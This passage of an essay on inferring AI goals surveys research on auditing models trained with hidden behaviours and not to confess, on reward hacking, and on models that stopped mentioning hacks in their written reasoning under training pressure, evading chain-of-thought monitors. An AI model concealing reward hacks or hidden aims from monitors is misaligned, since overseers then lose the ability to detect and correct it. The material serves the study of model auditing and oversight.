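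The researchers then added or subtracted this pattern while the model chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every strength, and the average bet rose slightly whether they added or subtracted the pattern. The information was in the network, but they found no sign that it controlled the bets. The test may have been weak, though, because steering with a nearly identical pattern also had little effect when the model was asked to classify outcomes as settled or not. The intervention may therefore not have changed how the model interpreted the situation.

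Arghal and colleagues had a similar difficulty. They replaced some of the agent's activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the agent's moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions used to decode the map, had no effect. Their results show that many of the agent's mistakes fit the decoded map, but not that the map caused them.

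### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can test inspection by training an aim into a model and asking investigators to find it. In a 2025 exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues, the hidden aim was reward hacking, which means getting a high score in ways the developers didn't intend. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an investigator that ran on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess.

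The investigator could always converse with the model and set its general instructions, and in most trials it had one other tool. It finished with ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. With conversation alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% and did not use the model's activations. This tool generated many opening passages and had the model continue them as plain text, outside its usual role as an assistant.

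Tools that read or changed activations helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered the rate by nearly four percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty was harmful overall, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the investigator to follow false leads.

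Some investigations failed even after a tool had found the right evidence. In one case, a model faked solutions to impossible programming problems. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can often interpret, found features connected with programming contests, but the investigator still asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. In another case, the autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though the text-continuation tool raised it to 15.

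These figures are a poor guide to how a skilled human team would do, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may use the tools better. But the task was easier than a real audit in one respect, because the investigator knew there was something to find. A harm weight that is too low might also be harder to spot than a planted behaviour, because any useful car accepts some risk to save time. The investigator would be looking for the wrong amount of risk-taking rather than something that shouldn't be there at all.

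An audit that finds nothing may be weak evidence too. In the hardest group of models, the average success rate was 22.2%. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has a hidden aim, and an audit with that success rate and no false alarms finds none. The probability then falls only to about 16%.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluator may find statements there about both the agent's beliefs and its priorities. For example, an agent might write that nobody is likely to check a file and that meeting the deadline matters more than following the rule. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, GPT-4o was used to look for reward hacking by a more advanced model during training. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

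This evidence is only as good as the link between what a model writes and what it does, and training can weaken that link. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, analyses a small training run that put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

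An evaluator who tracked only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the number that the model's reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without that pressure, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused it to stop mentioning them. In another passage, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in a commentary also called *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says that it avoids training directly against its monitors so that it can keep using written reasoning to spot problems.

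Developers can also train on a model's reasoning by accident and not notice for a long time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected two earlier models. An evaluator therefore needs to know how a model was trained before deciding how much weight to give its reasoning.

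Models can also learn to omit influences from their written reasoning even when training doesn't directly target that reasoning. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, rewarded models for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. After ordinary training, 88% of responses exploited a hint without mentioning it. The figure was 6% when the researchers first taught a model to report when hints influenced it. Developers can thus make written reasoning more informative, at least about the kind of influence they train the model to report.

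Models also need their reasoning more when a task is difficult. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Google's findings, the model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. Reasoning that a model needs to succeed is better evidence of its goals than a comment it could leave out without doing worse.

A model's general descriptions of itself deserve less trust. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, steered four language models while they answered personality questionnaires and, separately, played two games. In both games, continuing brings more reward but risks a loss. Steering with patterns derived from descriptions of risk-taking or adventurous people changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but changed the risks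 taken in none of 40. Steering with patterns derived from the models' own choices in the games changed their play in all 16 comparisons and had little effect on their answers. Combining a pattern of each kind could make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took more risks.

### Goals as interpretations

Interpretationists think that a system can have a goal without anything inside it that counts as that goal. For Dennett, having beliefs and desires just is behaving in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. Donald Davidson argued that we work out what people believe, want and mean together, by assuming that they are mostly right and reasonable. In his view, a fully informed interpreter who did this would miss nothing about what they believe.

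Philosophers have recently applied the idea to language models. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, describe interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view doesn't require the system to be conscious. In 2025, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman took an interpretationist approach to what ChatGPT wants.

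Interpretationism offers an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, which always fails to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann think an evaluator has to add the assumption of some competence to the observations. For Davidson, that assumption is part of what it means to attribute goals, so an interpretation on which the car wants to hit children but always fails is a bad one.

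The obvious objection is that two systems could behave alike for different reasons. One car might weigh the danger to a child, while another looks up its speed in an enormous table. An interpretationist can reply that behaviour includes everything a system would do, not just what it has done so far. A car that avoids injuries and a car that only avoids driving fast past vans will act differently once children step out more often, so they have different goals on this view too. If two cars would act identically in every possible situation, an interpretationist would say they have the same goals. This reply is strong, but it does little to help an evaluator who has seen the car in only a few situations.

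### Goals as inner causes

Realists about goals hold that goals are internal states that cause a system's behaviour. Such states would explain why a system acts similarly across many situations, and engineers would know what to repair. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that language models meet key conditions of each of the main philosophical theories of representation. However, representing the world is closer to having beliefs than to having goals, and Goldstein and Levinstein treat a model's dispositions to act as a separate question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that language models can plausibly have the intentions that would give their words meaning.

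Some experiments have found inner states that behave as a realist would expect. *The Value Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern in language models' activations that tracks whether things are going well. Strengthening it made a model express more confidence and reconsider its work less often, and weakening it made the model reconsider its work more often. When the researchers trained 50 models to prefer particular words, the pattern was also stronger for those words, although the training had not targeted it. This suggests that one inner quantity is connected both to preferences and to how a model carries out a task.

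In Kocielnik and colleagues' steering experiments on risk, by contrast, patterns derived from a model's choices in one game kept only 7% of their effect in the other. If a single inner attitude to risk had driven its play in both games, changing that attitude should have affected both. A realist can reply that a goal may be spread across many layers and patterns. The agent's map seems to have been spread out in this way, since its moves changed only when every layer was changed. That may be true of goals too, but the claim is untestable unless the realist can say what evidence would count against it.

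For a car, such a test might begin with an internal change that makes it more careful beside vans. The evaluator would then check whether the same change also makes it more careful beside hedges and at crossings, and whether the effect grows with the danger to people. If so, the car has something that works like a harm weight. If each place needs a different change, the car probably has a collection of habits and may have no inner harm weight.

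### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behaviour nor internal states can provide an objective measure of whether a system is pursuing a goal. They criticise a behavioural measure, proposed by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, of how well we can predict a system's choices by assuming it has a given goal. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese scores highly for wanting cheese. But it may want this particular piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All of these goals predict the same run, and the researcher chooses which ones to consider.

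A second mouse makes the goals harder to measure. If it moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or it may have a poor sense of smell, and the first mouse's best response depends on which is true. To calculate what either mouse should do, the researcher must first decide whether they are rivals or partners, so the measured goals depend on that decision.

Internal measures involve similar choices. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss a probe for goal-directedness that Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera trained on networks with two kinds of training objective, treating the networks with one kind as examples of goal-directedness. The probe's readings depend on whether those networks were good examples. The probe that mapped the grid could likewise sort cells only into categories that Arghal and colleagues had chosen. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well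 a formal model fits the system.

The best reply is that the choice of model doesn't determine the result. Langosco and colleagues chose to test whether their CoinRun agent was seeking the coin, but that choice didn't make the agent run past the coin when they moved it. Researchers can also offer the mouse other food to find out whether it wants cheese in particular. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that finer distinctions will always remain. That is true, but few of them matter to any given decision. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that failing to measure something within one model isn't evidence that it is absent.

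Their argument is strongest against the bare claim that a car "aims to avoid harm", because that claim doesn't specify which other aims the evaluator has considered. It is much weaker against the claim that a car slows because a child might be hidden by a van, rather than because of the van itself. An evaluator can test that claim by changing what the van could be hiding without moving the van.
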